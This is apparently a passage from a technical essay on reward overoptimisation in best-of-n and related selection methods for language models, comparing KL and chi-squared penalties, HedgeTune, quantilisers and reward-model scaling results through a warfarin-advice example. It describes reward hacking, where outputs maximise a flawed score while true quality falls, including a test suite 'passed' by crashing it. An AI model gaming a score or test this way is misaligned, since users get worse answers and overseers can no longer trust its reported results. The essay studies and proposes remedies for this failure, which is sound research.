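*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the effect of loosening a KL penalty depends on how the reward's errors are distributed. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare, loosening the penalty lets the true quality of the optimal policy grow without limit. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores with no more quality than the original model. Kwa and colleagues measured actual reward models and found that the errors appeared light-tailed. This is somewhat reassuring for current practice, but they note that heavy tails are common in real-world data and that future rewards may have them. An example of such a reward might be a test suite that a program can "pass" by crashing it.

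### Qualities that the score leaves out

Errors can also arise because the score omits something the user needs. Suppose an answer has 100 words to divide between instructions and warnings. With x words of instructions, the user's benefit is log x + log(100 − x), but the score counts only x. Raising x from 20 to 50 increases the benefit from 7.4 to 7.8, because the answer began with too few instructions. Beyond 50, the score keeps rising but the benefit falls. It is 4.6 at x = 99 and decreases without limit as x approaches 100.

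*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the general case, in which a person values many attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute can mean less of another. The paper works out exactly when optimising any such objective indefinitely drives the person's total utility arbitrarily low.

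The conclusion depends on conditions that a chatbot may not meet. The 100-word example ends in disaster only if the length is fixed, the loss grows without limit as an attribute approaches zero, and the search can reach that extreme. Best-of-n can't remove the warnings completely if every draft includes some, although training might. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments showed a milder version of the same pattern, in which completeness rose as correctness fell.

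### Finding the stopping point

Under the exponential weighting of q\*, average quality changes with 1/β at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and score among the system's current outputs. While this covariance is positive, higher-scoring outputs still tend to be better, so optimising harder raises average quality. If quality peaks at some strength of optimisation, a developer can look for the peak where the covariance reaches zero.

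Khalaf and colleagues turn this into a procedure called HedgeTune. The developer first collects a sample of outputs, each with a proxy score and a trusted judgement of its quality, perhaps from a stronger and slower model. The program converts the proxy scores to percentiles, estimates how average quality changes with the strength of the search, and finds the strength at which quality stops rising. The result is a number of draws for best-of-n, or a value of β for soft best-of-n. The developer calibrates once, and afterwards the system uses only the proxy score.

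In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the score perfectly accurate except for the top 5%, where a higher score meant lower quality. From about 50 draws onwards, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen β averaged a true reward 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. That threshold makes sense because the highest-scoring of 50 draws falls in the faulty top 5% about 92% of the time.

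They also trained small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where overoptimisation occurred, tuning found the point where quality peaked. For some reward models, the score was misleading from the start, and the best setting was to ignore it and sample from the original model.

Their theoretical case for the method is weaker than they claim. They state that for any bounded true reward, quality under best-of-n either moves steadily in one direction or has a single turning point. As a counterexample, suppose that outputs are good between the 50th and 99th percentiles of the score, bad from there to the 99.99th, and good above that. Best-of-n then returns a good output 49% of the time with one draw, 90% with ten, 10% with a thousand and almost always with a hundred thousand. Guaranteeing at most one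 turning point requires a further assumption about how quality varies with the score. A developer would be wise to test several values of n instead of trusting the first turning point a solver finds.

Calibration also can't fix a score that ranks answers badly. In the warfarin example with E at 1.6, stopping after two draws is best and gives correct advice 47% of the time. That is far better than the 1% from sixteen draws, but hardly better than no search.

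### Pessimism about high scores

A different approach limits the influence of high scores by replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(q/p) over q, while the chi-squared divergence is the average of q/p over q, minus one. If an output becomes a thousand times more probable, each unit of probability it receives adds 6.9 nats to the KL divergence and about 1,000 to the chi-squared divergence. Under the chi-squared penalty, q/p rises in proportion to the output's score above some cut-off, whereas under the KL penalty it rises exponentially with the score.

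In the warfarin example with E at 1.6, weights proportional to p(y|x) × r(x, y) give correct advice 55% of the time. Exponential weights give it at most 48% of the time, whatever the value of β. The proportional rule removes the refusal, which scores zero, but doesn't exaggerate E's small lead over D.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this penalty in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It draws drafts and accepts or rejects them at random according to their weights, so extra draws bring the output closer to a fixed target distribution instead of continuing to raise the score. They prove that the algorithm's guarantee doesn't get worse with more draws, while best-of-n eventually declines. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as draws increased, while accuracy under InferenceTimePessimism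 rose and levelled off.

They also prove a limit that no method of selection can avoid. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the original model's outputs. Let C measure how rarely the original model produces what an ideal one would. If the ideal always gave one particular answer, and the original gives it 1% of the time, C is 100. For any algorithm there are then cases in which it falls short of the ideal by at least

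¼ √(C ε²)

With C = 100 and an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is 0.25. A small average error can cause a shortfall this large because the error may come entirely from rare outputs. If one output in a thousand is bad but gets the maximum score, the average squared error is at most 0.001, but a pool of 1,000 drafts contains at least one such output 63% of the time.

When the score is reliable, a pessimistic rule may pass over an excellent draft. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) try to decide for each prompt how cautious to be. Their analysis favours exponential weights, which can pick out an exceptional draft, when very high scores are rare, and proportional weights when many drafts score near the maximum. (Hsu and colleagues call the crowded case heavy-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues use the term differently.) Their program estimates how crowded the top is from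 the highest scores in the pool, then sets the weighting somewhere between the two forms.

The experiments used up to 1,024 draws on three sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion. As the number of draws grew, best-of-n typically improved and then got worse. InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early, and the adaptive method reached higher accuracy without the later decline.

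The method has two weaknesses. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that its estimate is unreliable with fewer than about 50 drafts, and many products will draw fewer. The more fundamental weakness is that it uses only the reward model's scores. Many drafts may score highly because the model answers the question well or because the reward model overrates them, and the method can't distinguish these cases.

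### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor proposed a simpler form of restraint, the quantiliser, in 2016. It ranks outputs by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of the original distribution, where q is a number between 0 and 1. For example, a program could draw 64 drafts and return a random one of the best 16, which corresponds to q = 0.25.

The attraction is a guarantee that needs no knowledge of the reward model's errors. Let c(y) be any harm that an output might do, measured as a number that is never negative. A quantiliser raises no output's probability above p(y|x)/q, so

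average harm ≤ Σ [p(y|x)/q] c(y) = (average harm of the original model) / q

If the original model gives a disastrous answer once in 10,000 replies, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 gives one at most once in 100 replies, even if the score ranks disastrous answers highest.

Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because it can only return an output from its pool of n samples, and the chance that a given output is in the pool is at most n times its original probability. Best-of-100 can therefore multiply average harm by at most 100, the same limit as a quantiliser with q = 0.01. The quantiliser's choice averages the 99.5th percentile of the score, and best-of-100's averages the 99.0th. In practice, though, people running best-of-n don't usually treat n as a limit on harm.

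The guarantee is weak if the original model often gives harmful answers. In the warfarin example, the model already gives the dangerous "Yes" (E) 25% of the time. If E scores highest, the quantiliser returns it every time with q = 0.25. With q = 0.5, it returns E half the time and correct advice the other half. The guarantee allows both results. It is most useful when disasters are very rare in ordinary output but a strong search might find them.

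Long tasks weaken it further. If a system quantilises each of ten successive steps with q = 0.5, the probability of a particular sequence can rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Applying the rule once to whole sequences avoids this, but the program then has to generate many complete attempts. The quantiliser also discards useful information when the score is reliable, because it treats every draft inside the cut-off alike.

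### Is the remedy a better objective?

A sceptic could reply that overoptimisation happens because the score is wrong, so a developer should improve the score and then optimise it as hard as possible, rather than optimise a flawed score cautiously. The warfarin example supports this view. With E at 1.6, the best pool size gives correct advice 47% of the time. If a better reward model lowers E to 0.8, sixteen draws give correct advice more than 99.9% of the time.

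The experiments also partly support this. Gao and colleagues found that b, the coefficient that governs the decline in gold reward, shrank steadily as the reward model grew. More training data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

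Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how much harder a developer can optimise with more data. In their mathematical model, the rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M is the number of comparisons, K the limit on KL divergence, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that the average gain in true reward can't exceed

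σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling. If p is 0.01 and there are 3,000 comparisons, the second term is 4.1, so the ceiling stops rising at 4.1 nats (about 165 draws), where the gain is at most 2.9σ. With 300,000 comparisons, it stops rising at 8.7 nats (about 16,000 draws), where the gain is at most 4.2σ. Collecting 100 times as much data therefore makes about 100 times as many draws potentially useful but raises the ceiling on the gain by less than half.

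To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They evaluated best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest model, a curve proportional to the square root of log M fitted the peak gold reward with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit, while a curve proportional to M reached only 0.571. Log M fitted about as well as its square root, so the exact formula for that model is uncertain, but every curve that fitted well rose slowly and flattened. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

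Their theory also suggests a kind of score that would remove the problem. If each output's score were its expected true reward given the data, doubtful outputs would score close to the overall average. The average score of the selected outputs would then equal their average true reward, so maximising the score would not reduce true reward on average. Because such a score already builds in caution, the choice between a better objective and weaker optimisation is less stark than the sceptic supposes. Ordinary reward models don't have this property, because they are trained to predict choices on familiar outputs, which leaves their scores for unfamiliar ones almost unconstrained.

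Even an ideal estimate of this kind needs data that measure the right thing. If raters prefer the reassuring "Yes", more comparisons will only increase the reward model's confidence that E is best. Gao and colleagues' experiments and Aouad and colleagues' experiments can't show this failure, because both measure success using the same source that provided the labels. Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, in which answers got worse even with a stronger judge, come closer to testing it.

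Searching over more candidates can also require more data. Under Hanneke and colleagues' definition, a standard is learnable if a finite number of marked examples is enough, but that number can depend on how many candidates the program has to choose from. A reward model that is good enough to choose among four drafts may therefore not be good enough to choose among four thousand.

Improving the objective therefore works best in repeated rounds. In each round, a developer optimises for a while, collects fresh judgements of the new outputs and retrains the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into k such rounds would add b d log k to the final gold reward, where d is the total distance. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it must fail once the rounds become very short. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell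 also show that letting the person update an incomplete objective over time can lead to better outcomes. Both benefits depend on someone noticing what has gone wrong. For example, a pharmacist who reviews the answers that best-of-n now favours would quickly see too many confident "Yes" replies.
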